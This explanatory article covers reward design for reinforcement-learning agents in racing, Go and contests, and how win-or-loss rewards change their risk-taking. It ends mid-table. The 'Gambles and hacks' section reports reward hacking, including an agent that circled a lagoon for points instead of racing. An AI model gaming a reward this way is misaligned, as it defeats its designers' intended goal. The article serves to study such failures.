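# Reward design for AI agents trained on win-or-loss signals, and the risk-taking it induces

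## What does it mean to train an agent on wins and losses?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game or simulator, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Such programs have beaten champions at Go and poker, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*.

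The designer of an agent chooses what earns a reward, and the agent learns through training how to act to earn it. In a contest, the natural choice is to reward only winning, but a designer can also reward the margin of victory, the finishing place, or progress along the way. Agents trained on these different signals play differently. Some protect a lead, others lose it by trying to extend it, and occasionally one collects the reward without really competing.

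### The learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state.

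For example, several research groups have built agents that do the job of a Formula 1 pit wall, the engineers who decide when a car changes its tyres. The state includes the lap number, tyre wear and the gaps to other cars. Each episode is one race, and once a lap the agent either keeps the car out or calls it in for soft, medium or hard tyres.

The return is the total reward over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 it is a plain sum, and with a lower γ distant rewards count for less. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (Thomas, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a race strategist trained on the Mercedes team's simulator with γ = 0.99, so a reward of 2,500 fifty laps ahead counts for about 1,500 now. Discounting also introduces a mild preference for winning sooner, which the designer may not have considered.

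Most methods estimate the return in advance. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discounting, then V(s) is the probability of winning from s.

One large family of methods changes the policy directly. Write J(θ) for the expected return as a function of the network's parameters θ. The policy gradient, which is the direction to nudge the parameters so that J rises, is

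∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where the average E runs over the states and actions that the policy itself visits. The term ∇ log π(a | s) points towards making action a more likely in state s, and Q(s, a) sets the size of the push. REINFORCE, the classic version from 1992, puts the return actually observed in place of Q. Under an undiscounted win-or-loss reward this has an odd result. Every move in a won game gets credit for the same win, blunders included, and only over many games do the good moves pull ahead of the bad ones.

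Practitioners usually subtract V(s), the expected return from state s, from the return before computing the gradient estimate. Ding notes that this makes the estimate less noisy and keeps it correct on average. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the agent already wins 90% of the time from some position, another win has a weight of 0.1 and a loss has a weight of −0.9, so a loss changes the policy much more than a win does.

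### Self-play

A contest needs an opponent, and in self-play the agent plays against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic scheme. One agent learns while a frozen copy runs the other car. Once the learner stops improving, the new version replaces the frozen copy and the process starts again.

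Evenly matched opponents are important when only wins are rewarded. Against a rival that always loses, every game returns the same reward, so the return always matches the agent's estimate and the agent learns nothing. But an agent facing its equal wins about half the time however strong both have become, so the win rate no longer measures progress. Fieni and colleagues instead rank their agents by Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

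### What the reward can pay for

Suppose the pit-wall agent earns 1 for finishing ahead of its rival and 0 otherwise. Winning by a tenth of a second then earns the same reward as winning by a minute, and the margin of a defeat doesn't matter either. The same thing happens in Go, where the player with more points at the end wins. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leela Zero Score* that AlphaGo and its successors, which learned from wins and losses, treat all winning final positions as equivalent and therefore play suboptimal moves late in the game.

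Fieni and colleagues rejected a reward based only on winning for their two-car races because they judged that it destabilises training, arrives too rarely, and encourages agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. Their reward also includes the margin between the cars. Every lap, the agent receives minus its gap to the rival in seconds (the gap is positive when the agent is behind), and it gets a fixed bonus at the end if it finishes ahead.

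A reward based only on the final margin would give the agent no extra incentive to win. Turning a one-second defeat into a one-second win would be worth two seconds, the same as stretching a win from 20 seconds to 22. Fieni and colleagues instead add up the gap over every lap, so a car that led most of the way and lost at the finish can earn more from the gap than a car that trailed most of the way and won. The bonus counters this effect, and they set it to roughly the size of the accumulated gap reward. Even so, they warn that agents with similar total rewards may differ in performance, which is one reason for the separate Elo ranking.

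Thomas and colleagues reward their agent for its finishing place, at 100 times the championship points: 25 for first, 18 for second, then 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 down to tenth. Places 11 to 20 earn nothing. Saving time therefore increases this reward only if it gains the agent a place in the top ten. Moving from second to first adds 700, while moving from tenth to ninth adds only 100. Before the finish, the agent receives only a token reward of 1 for an ordinary lap and some penalties for needless or invalid stops. Thomas and colleagues deliberately left out intermediate rewards because, they argued, nobody can tell halfway through a race whether a decision was a good one.

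*Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) instead gives the agent a dense reward, meaning one that arrives at every step. Each reward is a constant minus the time of the lap just driven, so the total is highest when the agent's race time is lowest. The formula doesn't include opponents, so the agent's finishing position has no effect on its reward.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) applies a finer-grained version of this to drone racing. It describes the usual progress reward as the distance the drone has just closed towards the next gate. A drone trained on that reward has no reason to block a rival, and it loses reward whenever it backs away from a gate to get round an obstacle. Pasumarti and colleagues instead gave a reward of 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it from behind, and 50 for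 completing a lap first, with deductions for crashing and for sharp turning commands. They call this reward sparse, which it is compared with a reward at every control step, but it still gives the drone much more information than a single number at the finish.

Designers who want some of each add signals together, and the weights then decide what the agent is really after. Méndez and Thraves (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, subtract each lap time in seconds, add 300 for every championship point, and add 150 × (21 − p) for finishing in place p. They included the last term because points alone cannot tell 11th from 20th. Leaving lap times and penalties aside, the payments at the end of a race compare like this:

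| Finishing place | Win or loss | Thomas and colleagues | Méndez and Thraves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2,500 | 10,500 |
| 2nd | 0 | 1,800 | 8,250 |
| 10th | 0 | 100 | 1,950 |
| 11th | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 20th | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Méndez and Thraves combine lap time and finishing place in their reward, with each place gained worth at least 150 seconds of race time. Lap time therefore guides the agent during the race but will seldom outweigh a finishing place. Pasqualini and colleagues describe the target of KataGo, an open-source Go program, as also combining two signals, in a weighted sum of the win rate and a nonlinear function of the score difference.

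Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. These rewards can change which strategy is best, but potential-based shaping avoids this by making them cancel out over an episode.

### Three things called variance

Researchers use the word "variance" for three different things, and only one of them has to do with taking risks.

A trained policy that is no longer being updated will still get different results over a hundred races, because in some of them safety cars come out or overtaking moves fail. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures this spread in two ways. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in a set fraction of the worst cases, for example the worst 5%, so it includes the rare disasters that the interquartile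 range leaves out.

Gradient variance is noise in the learning process. Each update is based on a sample of episodes, and a different sample would have changed the parameters differently. A cautious driving policy can have a noisier gradient than a reckless one. The experiments in *Variance Reduction for Policy-Gradient Methods via Empirical Variance Minimization* (2022) lowered gradient variance in every case, in one environment by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the measured variance of the reward did not reflect the reduction. The paper treats the connection between gradient variance and reward variance as an open question.

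Variation between training runs is separate from an agent's risk-taking. Training the same algorithm twice from different random seeds can produce two different policies. In the simulated movement tasks of *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), the spread from testing one agent on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the spread between runs. Wide error bars on a learning curve can therefore reflect unreliable training and reveal very little about how much risk any one agent takes. Chan and colleagues also apply CVaR to the final performance of a set of training runs and call the result "risk across runs". The term can mislead, because it describes a risk to the engineer who has to pick a run, not one the agent chooses to take.

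Pasumarti and colleagues' drones provide an example of each. During learning, the reward curves varied more across three random seeds in competitive training than in solo training. The trained policy flew at up to 9.9 metres per second against an active rival, but only 8.7 once the rival had crashed and the bonuses for leading were no longer in dispute. Pasumarti and colleagues call the slower flight risk-averse.

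Risk-taking here means choosing a wider spread of results in some underlying quantity, such as points, speed or safety, when a narrower one is available. The definition refers to an underlying quantity because the standard agent is indifferent to spread in the return itself. It maximises the average return, which *R2L* (2025) calls risk-neutral control. A separate branch of the field, risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, changes the objective to penalise variability in the return, as *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) explains.

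A risk-neutral agent can still gamble with its finishing place if the reward doesn't rise evenly from one place to the next. Suppose a car is certain to finish 12th unless it takes a gamble that ends in 10th or 20th with equal chance. On Thomas and colleagues' scale, counting only the reward for the finish, 12th earns 0 and the gamble averages 50, so gambling is the better choice. On Méndez and Thraves' scale, ignoring lap times, 12th earns 1,350 and the gamble averages 1,050, so the agent does better to stay in 12th.

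### Gambles and hacks

Dharna and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The fault may lie in the reward, when behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules misses the goal behind them, or in the environment, when the reward is reasonable but a bug or missing constraint lets the agent bypass the task. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

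In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues gave an example of a faulty reward, using a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They trained an agent on the game's own score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. If the reward had been for finishing first, the agent would have received nothing for this behavior.

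*Suphx* (2020) describes a program that plays Japanese Mahjong, where the final reward depends on each player's rank after 8 to 12 rounds. In one example, the agent enters the last round with a big lead and a good hand. A version trained on round scores makes a discard that could help it win the round but puts first place at serious risk. A version trained towards the final game reward discards the safest tile and finishes first. The risky discard is bad judgement for a player with a big lead, but it is still a legitimate play in Mahjong.

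A fair test is whether the agent achieves the intended goal when its strategy works. If the risky tile works, the agent wins a round, which is what the round score was meant to measure. The boat, however, can circle perfectly for hours without winning a race.

The usual formal definition is broader than this test. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a true reward and its proxy hackable if one policy can score strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. Judging by that last hand, round score and final rank would probably qualify, as do the boat's score and winning the race. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates this definition and adds that hackability, which is a property of a pair of rewards, does not settle whether the policy that training produces will do well or badly.

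## When does a win-or-loss reward make a risky move worth taking?

An agent rewarded only for winning should accept a wider spread of results when it expects to lose, and avoid a wider spread when it expects to win. A short calculation shows why. Mathematicians and economists have worked out versions of it for sport, gambling and contests with many players.

### Trailing and leading

Let M be the final margin, meaning the agent's score minus its rival's, so that the agent wins if M is above zero. Suppose M follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and spread s, where the spread is the standard deviation. Then

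P(win) = P(M > 0) = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since Φ rises with z, the best option is the one with the highest m/s. If m is negative, a larger s brings m/s up towards zero and the chance of winning up towards 50%. If m is positive, a larger s brings m/s down towards zero, and the chance of winning falls towards 50%.

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe play and a risky one, first when it is trailing and then when it is leading:

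| Situation | Play | Average margin | Spread | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing | Safe | −5 | 5 | 15.9% |
| Trailing | Risky | −8 | 16 | 30.9% |
| Leading | Safe | +5 | 5 | 84.1% |
| Leading | Risky | +8 | 16 | 69.1% |

In both situations, the play that wins more often has the worse average margin. An agent that maximised its average margin would therefore do the opposite, playing safe when trailing and gambling when leading.

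The formula also shows how much average margin an agent should give up for a wider spread. When the agent trails, its safe play has m/s = −1, so a play with a spread of 16 is better if its average margin is above −16. This average margin can be up to 11 points lower than the safe play's. When the agent leads, a play with that spread needs an average margin above +16 to be worth taking.

Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, derives this rule for team sports. If a final score is the sum of many independent plays, the margin is roughly normally distributed by the central limit theorem. In one example, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Switching to three-pointers lowers its average score by 10% but raises the variance by about 90%. Against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers, the switch is worthwhile once the deficit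 exceeds about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or 8 points with 20 possessions left. A team with a lead should reduce variance, for example by conceding one point for certain rather than taking a 50% chance of conceding two.

The variable m is the expected final margin, not the current score. Suppose a racing driver is 5 seconds behind a rival and gains 0.2 seconds a lap. With 40 laps left, the driver can expect to finish 3 seconds ahead and should avoid risk. With the same 5-second gap and only 10 laps left, the driver can expect to finish 3 seconds behind and should look for a gamble.

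The normal curve is only an approximation. Skinner found that his rule matched the exact calculation for the basketball team when about ten or more possessions remained. The rule was less accurate for American football's "Hail Mary", a very long pass with a small chance of success, because a team that relies on this pass usually needs just one to work, and the normal curve describes a single all-or-nothing event badly.

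### The same result for an agent that acts step by step

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, model the problem as a Markov decision process inspired by robot soccer. At each of 120 steps, a team picks one of three styles of play. Balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of a goal. Offensive play gives the team a 25% chance and its opponent 50%. Defensive play gives the team a 1% chance and its opponent 2%. Balanced play has the best average goal difference, so a team that maximises goal difference plays it throughout, winning 44.2% of games, losing 44.2% and drawing the rest.

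McMillen and Veloso then computed the best policy for a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This policy switches to an attacking style when the team is well behind and a defensive style when it is well ahead, and the deficit or lead needed to trigger a switch shrinks as time runs out. It wins about 50% of games and loses about 35%, even though the team concedes more goals than it scores when playing either style. Go programs trained on wins likewise give up points to protect a lead.

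The best action depends on the score and the time remaining, so the agent must observe both. McMillen and Veloso added them to the state before solving the problem. An agent that cannot observe the score cannot learn to attack only when it is behind.

The mathematics magazine Chalkdust has a simpler example, in which the average score is zero whatever the strategy. A player has ten turns and on each one tosses up to ten fair coins, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail. The opponent finishes on exactly 5 points. Tossing all ten coins every turn wins 31% of the time. Tossing many coins when behind, and none after reaching 6 points, wins 51% of the time. The second strategy wins more often without raising the average score because its wins tend to be narrow and its losses heavy.

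### Why the return itself carries no attitude to risk

The trailing agent looks like a risk-lover and the leading agent looks cautious, but both can be the same agent with the same reward. Without discounting, a win-or-loss return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the single number p fixes its whole distribution. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). An agent with a utility function u has an expected utility of

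u(0) + p · [u(1) − u(0)]

which rises with p as long as the agent prefers winning to losing. The curvature of u, which is how economists usually represent risk aversion, has nothing to act on when there are only two outcomes. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, make the same point about contestants competing for a single prize. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, add a condition, which is that people treat a gamble over gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds.

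This makes it hard for a designer to use CVaR to make such an agent cautious. If the return is only win or loss, CVaR at 5% is 0 for any agent that loses at least 5% of the time, so an agent that wins 20% of its games gets the same CVaR as one that wins 90%.

Penalizing variance can make an agent prefer to lose on purpose. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the designer subtracts twice the variance from the mean. An agent with probability p of winning then scores p − 2p(1 − p), so certain defeat scores 0 while a 10% chance of winning scores −0.08. A designer who wants caution has to apply the penalty to something that affects the result, such as speed or damage, instead of to the result itself.

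The argument fails when a draw is possible, because the value of a draw then affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a team can settle for a draw or try an attack that wins 45% of the time and loses otherwise. Under McMillen and Veloso's reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the attack averages −0.1, so the team should settle for the draw. Under football league points, with 3 for a win and 1 for a draw, the attack averages 1.35, so the team should try it. The argument also fails under discounting, which makes an early win worth more than a late one.

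### Bold play

A gambler who needs a fixed sum faces the same problem without an opponent. Dubins and Savage (1965), in *How to gamble if you must*, studied how such a gambler should bet. Siegrist's article, also titled *How to Gamble If You Must*, works through the simplest case, called red and black. Each bet wins the stake with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, and the gambler plays until reaching the target or going broke.

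A timid gambler stakes one unit every time. Starting with x units and aiming for a, with p different from one half, the chance of success is

f(x, a) = [(q/p)^x − 1] / [(q/p)^a − 1]

A bold gambler stakes everything when holding less than half the target, and otherwise stakes just enough to reach it. A gambler with exactly half the target therefore makes one bet and succeeds with probability p. For a gambler who wants to turn 10 units into 20, the formula gives these chances:

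| Stake on each bet | 45% chance per bet | 50% chance per bet | 55% chance per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 units | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 5 units | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 units | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Bold play helps here because it stakes less money at bad odds. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, a gambler loses a tenth of a unit on average for every unit staked. The bold gambler stakes 10 units in total and so loses 1 unit on average. The timid gambler makes about 76 one-unit bets before the game ends and loses 7.6 units on average. Their average final fortunes are therefore 9 and 2.4 units. Since both finish with either 20 units or nothing, the bold gambler succeeds 45% of the time and the timid gambler 12%.

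Dubins and Savage showed that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler. Bold play never stakes more than the gambler needs to reach the target. A gambler with 15 units and a target of 20 stakes 5, which leaves 10 for a second try if the bet loses, and succeeds about 70% of the time. Siegrist shows that bold play is one of infinitely many optimal strategies. In another, a gambler with less than half the target first plays boldly to reach half, then stakes everything.

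Bold betting is not optimal when the odds favour the gambler, as the last column of the table shows. Small bets then give the advantage time to accumulate, and if the casino allows arbitrarily small bets, the gambler can bring the chance of success as close to 100% as they like. Under some betting limits, always staking as much as the rules and the target allow is not the best strategy even when the odds are against the gambler.

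A gambler with good odds still has to bet big when the deadline is close, because one-unit bets cannot turn 10 units into 20 in fewer than ten rounds. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that must not run out of resources. Under certain conditions, an optimal agent with a small budget seeks risk near the end of its horizon. Large budgets and long horizons encourage caution, because the agent has more to gain from surviving.

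### Contests with many players

In a contest, the result needed to win depends on the rivals, who can gamble too. Seel and Strack model this with n players who each start with the same fortune x₀, which then follows a Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. The drift is the fortune's average change per unit of time. Each player sees only their own fortune, can stop at any time, and must stop if it reaches zero. The player who stops with the highest fortune wins the only prize.

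Suppose the drift is zero and there are two players. If one always stops at once with 100, the other can play until they reach 101 or go bankrupt. They reach 101 in 100 out of 101 attempts, so they win about 99% of contests instead of half. The first player then has a reason to gamble too, and stopping at 101 is no longer enough to win reliably. In equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, both spread their stopping levels over a range.

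Feng and Hobson (2018), in *Gambling in Contests with Regret*, give a new derivation of this equilibrium. With zero drift, the chance that a player stops at or below level x is

F(x) = (x / (n·x₀))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and n·x₀

With ten players, final fortunes can reach ten times the starting fortune. The median player ends with 10/512 of the starting fortune, or about 2%, and about 77% of players end with less than they started with. Because the gambles are fair, players still break even on average.

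A player who stops at x wins if all nine rivals stop lower, which happens with probability F(x)⁹ = x/(10·x₀). The chance of winning is therefore proportional to x. Doubling x doubles that chance and losing everything reduces it to zero, so a fair double-or-nothing gamble leaves the player's overall chance of winning unchanged, provided the doubled amount is no more than 10·x₀.

Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, extend the model to prizes for lower ranks. Their formulas give the following results for ten players with zero drift, with all levels as multiples of the starting fortune:

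| Who gets a prize | Highest level | Winner's average | Median level | Share ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 10 | 5.3 | 0.02 | 77% |
| Top five, equally | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 50% |
| Everyone but last, equally | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 23% |

Nutz and Zhang call one prize scheme more unequal than another if, for every k, the top k places receive at least as large a share of the total. They prove that more unequal prizes make players gamble for longer on average, whatever the drift. Winner-takes-all is the most unequal scheme, more so than Formula 1 points, which reward the top ten places on a falling scale.

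Whether the extra gambling is bad depends on which result the designer cares about. Winner-takes-all always gives the highest expected result for first place, even with negative drift, when fortunes tend to shrink. It also gives the highest average across all players if the drift is positive, within the range where the equilibrium exists. If the drift is negative, it gives the lowest average, and the average is highest when everyone but the last player gets an equal prize. With ten players and zero drift, equal prizes for the top seven give the best fifth-place result.

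Seel and Strack find that average losses are largest when the drift is only slightly negative. Players facing very poor odds stop almost immediately and lose little, while those facing slightly bad odds continue for a long time. A player who starts behind takes even more risk. With zero drift and starting fortunes of 50 and 100, the poorer player plays until reaching 100 or going bankrupt, and uses the richer player's strategy only after reaching 100. The poorer player therefore goes bankrupt before catching up half the time and wins a quarter of contests.

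Embrey and colleagues tested the model on 240 students, using a random walk that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second. The final value averaged 14.7 when the chance of moving up was 49.6%, 12.9 at 47%, and 14.7 at 33.8%. The drop at 47% was larger than the theory predicted.

However, Embrey and colleagues also ran a version without a rival, in which the chance of a prize rose in proportion to the final value. Stopping immediately was the best choice in that version, yet the students gambled about as much as in the contest. So the experiment confirms the pattern but doesn't show that the contest caused it.

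### Hail Marys

Rivals in a race can usually see each other, which affects when a risky move is worth taking. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race between two contestants who know the gap between them and pay a running cost to stay in. Each can advance safely at a fixed speed or make a risky move with a different average speed and a random component. In the basic version, the race ends at a random moment and whoever is ahead wins the whole prize.

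If both play safe, the gap never changes and the follower never wins. The follower therefore keeps taking the risky move, however low the move's average return, until it falls so far behind that it gives up. It gives up sooner when the risky move is worse.

The leader never takes the risky move if it is no faster on average than the safe one. If its average advantage is large enough relative to its spread, the leader always takes it. In between, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to dropping out, because a lucky jump could then end the contest. Liu proves that these equilibria are unique only within a class that meets certain mathematical conditions.

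Some evidence suggests that people also take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), trailing participants chose unsafe development more often than leading ones. But the unsafe option offered faster progress, so trailing participants could have chosen it for its speed rather than its wider spread of outcomes.

### Applying the results to trained agents

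All these calculations assume that the player maximises its probability of winning, and an undiscounted win-or-loss reward trains an agent to do the same. The agent therefore needs no separate incentive to take risks, though it may not learn which risks are worth taking.

The calculations mostly assume that the odds are known, but a trained agent relies on estimates, which may be poor in positions it has rarely reached. A gambler who mistakes a 55% bet for a 45% one, and so stakes all 10 units at once instead of one at a time, cuts the chance of doubling them from 88% to 55%. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the true odds are, so a gambler can sometimes do well without knowing them. But that result covers one very simple game, and a learned policy has no such guarantee.

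Equilibrium play is a bigger assumption. An agent trained against a frozen opponent learns to beat that opponent, and the best amount of risk depends on what the opponent does. If the opponent always stops at 100, the best response is a tiny gamble to reach 101 rather than the long gambles of the equilibrium. Self-play may bring agents closer to equilibrium, but Seel and Strack's equilibrium would be hard to maintain. Once the rivals play it, every stopping rule that keeps the fortune within the range gives the same overall chance of winning, so a learner has no incentive to keep its own mixture of stopping levels.

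Real agents also have less freedom to choose their spread than the player in the zero-drift contest, who can add any amount without lowering its average result. In sport, as Skinner notes, a play usually becomes less effective the more a team uses it, because the defence adapts. This favours mixing plays over using only the riskiest one. A racing drone can slow down once its lead is safe, but flying faster changes both its average lap time and its chance of crashing.

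A rival can also interfere with a gamble, because what matters is how much the margin between the two competitors varies. A safety car that delays both cars by the same amount doesn't change the margin. A leader can therefore copy the follower's pit stop, so that much of the luck in the follower's gamble affects both cars equally.

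## What changes when the agent is paid by the margin instead?

Programmers have tried both win-or-loss and margin rewards in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19, each trying to surround more territory. Captured stones come off the board, so one fight can swing the score by dozens of points. White receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The game ends with a score, but tournament results depend only on who won.

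A perfect Go player could maximise the margin without ever losing a winnable game. Go has no luck or hidden information, so in any winnable position, the play with the largest guaranteed margin also wins. For real programs, maximising the margin can conflict with winning because they can't calculate every line of play to the end of the game. They average over the outcomes they estimate are possible, and the move with the best average margin is often not the move that wins most often.

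### Playing for territory

Older Go programs mostly picked the move they expected to gain the most territory. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, argued that this would make sense in a match played for a dollar a point, but not in a tournament. His example was a game that his own program, Go Intellect, lost. It was about 20 points ahead and could have practically settled the game by making a large group of stones safe. Instead, it chose a move that seemed to gain more territory, and the opponent killed the group.

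Suppose Black is 10 points ahead on the rest of a Go board and has a group worth 40 points to whichever side ends up with it. Securing the group gives a certain win by 50. Taking 20 points elsewhere leaves the group with an 80% chance of survival, so Black wins by 70 or loses by 10, which averages 54. A program rewarded by the margin takes the 20 points and accepts a 20% chance of losing a game it could have won for certain.

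Chen's remedy was to estimate the chance of winning directly. After move 100, his formula was

chance of winning = 0.5 · (1 + S/F)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where S is the lead in points and F is the number of points on the board where boundaries are still open. A 20-point lead with 40 open points gives 75%. Chen remarked that a human expert with that lead at move 130 would almost certainly win, so he fitted the formula to the weak programs of the time.

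The new version played well on quiet boards but was slightly weaker than the ordinary Go Intellect when the survival of groups was still undecided, because it couldn't estimate the outcomes of fights accurately. Chen had more success keeping territory as the goal and adjusting it for the estimated chance of winning. The program attacked less when it was probably winning and more when it was probably losing. It also added 10 points to its evaluation of any position with a winning chance above 99%, and subtracted 10 when the chance was below 1%. A program that can't estimate its chance of winning accurately may do better with a goal it can measure, such as territory.

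### AlphaGo when it was ahead

Monte Carlo tree search made winning chances much easier to estimate. The method builds a tree of possible continuations and scores each move by the average result of the simulations that pass through it. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, combined this search with neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes its reward as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the end of the game. The team then trained a value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. The search averaged the network's predictions with the results of fast simulated games, and AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

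A program like this has almost no reason to protect points once it is well ahead. Suppose the chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the expected lead in points. In a close game, a three-point mistake that turns a lead of half a point into a deficit of 2.5 cuts the chance of winning from 62% to 8%. With a lead of 10, the same mistake cuts it from 99.995% to 99.91%, a drop probably smaller than the error in the program's own estimate. In *SAI*, an extended account of their program, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) liken this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which a neural network stops learning because the signal that should correct it becomes too small.

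When all moves look equally good, something other than the win estimate has to pick the move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) notes that the usual search formula then divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the policy network's initial preferences. The program therefore plays the move that network initially rates highest, which is often a good move anyway. *SAI*, an earlier paper also by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, includes a position on a 7×7 board where White wins with every move, even a pass, but only one move wins by the maximum margin. Networks playing purely to win chose that move more than 90% of the time. They chose the highest-scoring move less reliably in three other positions, where giving some weight to points helped.

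AlphaGo was not publicly available, so Morandin, Amato and colleagues measured the habit in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. In their conference paper *SAI*, Leela Zero and a points-seeking version of SAI each played 200 games on a 9×9 board against the same weaker network. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which was which. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and 18 of SAI's.

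Leela Zero was nevertheless the stronger program, beating that version of SAI in 359 of 400 games. Wasting points did not hurt it, because only wins counted. But wasted points matter to people who want to learn the best move from the program, and they matter in handicap games, where a strong program starts so far behind that every move looks equally hopeless.

### AlphaGo when it was behind

Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th. A news report reposted on us-patent.info (2016) quotes tweets by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

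AlphaGo still estimated that it was more likely to win when it made its mistake at move 79, so the mistake was not a desperate gamble. The strange moves came later. In *Wishful Thinking*, Anders Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. Such moves lose points or use up chances that might have been useful later.

Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, blames the way the search averages its results. Suppose AlphaGo has a 20% chance of winning if it plays quietly. A threat would raise that to 90% if Lee ignored it but lower it to 15% if he answered correctly. If the search spends nine-tenths of its simulations on the correct answer and a tenth on other replies, the threat scores 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 90% = 22.5%, which is higher than the quiet move's 20%. But Lee will answer correctly, so the threat's true value is 15%. With more simulations, the search concentrates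 on the best reply and the error shrinks.

An empty threat reduces the chance of winning, so it is a mistake even for a player who cares only about winning, although it can look like the kind of gamble a trailing player ought to take. When every move has an estimated chance of winning close to zero, small errors in the search can determine which one the program plays.

Lee was also short of time. A message to the math-fun mailing list, *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, points out that he had used up his two hours and two of his three overtime periods, and had to play every move within a minute. It argues that a top human in AlphaGo's place would have complicated the game and set him problems he couldn't solve in time. AlphaGo's value network took only the board position as input and was trained on games between copies of the same program, so it couldn't identify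 which losing positions would be hard for a tired person with a minute to move.

### Leela Zero Score

Go programmers widely believed that training on the score difference didn't work. Pasqualini and colleagues found no published evidence either way, and tested the belief with Leela Zero Score, a version of Leela Zero for the 9×9 board. Its network predicted the final score difference, and its search preferred moves with a higher expected score.

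Each training cycle began with 2,000 games of self-play. The program played on even when passing would have won the game, because it might still gain points. A newly trained network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it, so Pasqualini and colleagues trained their networks on points but selected them by wins. They decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a replacement, and training reached that limit after 1.4 million games.

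The best network then played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. It lost 14–1, although it had a clear advantage several times. Its only win came in one of the five games in which it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to extend its margin instead of settling for a narrow victory, and lost as a result. Chen had warned about this, and Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that the training target may have caused it.

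They also observed that the program wouldn't sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, and didn't foresee such sacrifices by its opponent. The score target explains this less well, because an agent that maximises its final score should give up three stones to gain ten points elsewhere. Its failure to do so looks more like weak play.

Pasqualini and colleagues also compared it with SAI, which the same group had trained on wins and losses. Leela Zero Score had these results against SAI networks of different strengths:

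| SAI network's Elo rating | Games won by Leela Zero Score |
|---|---|
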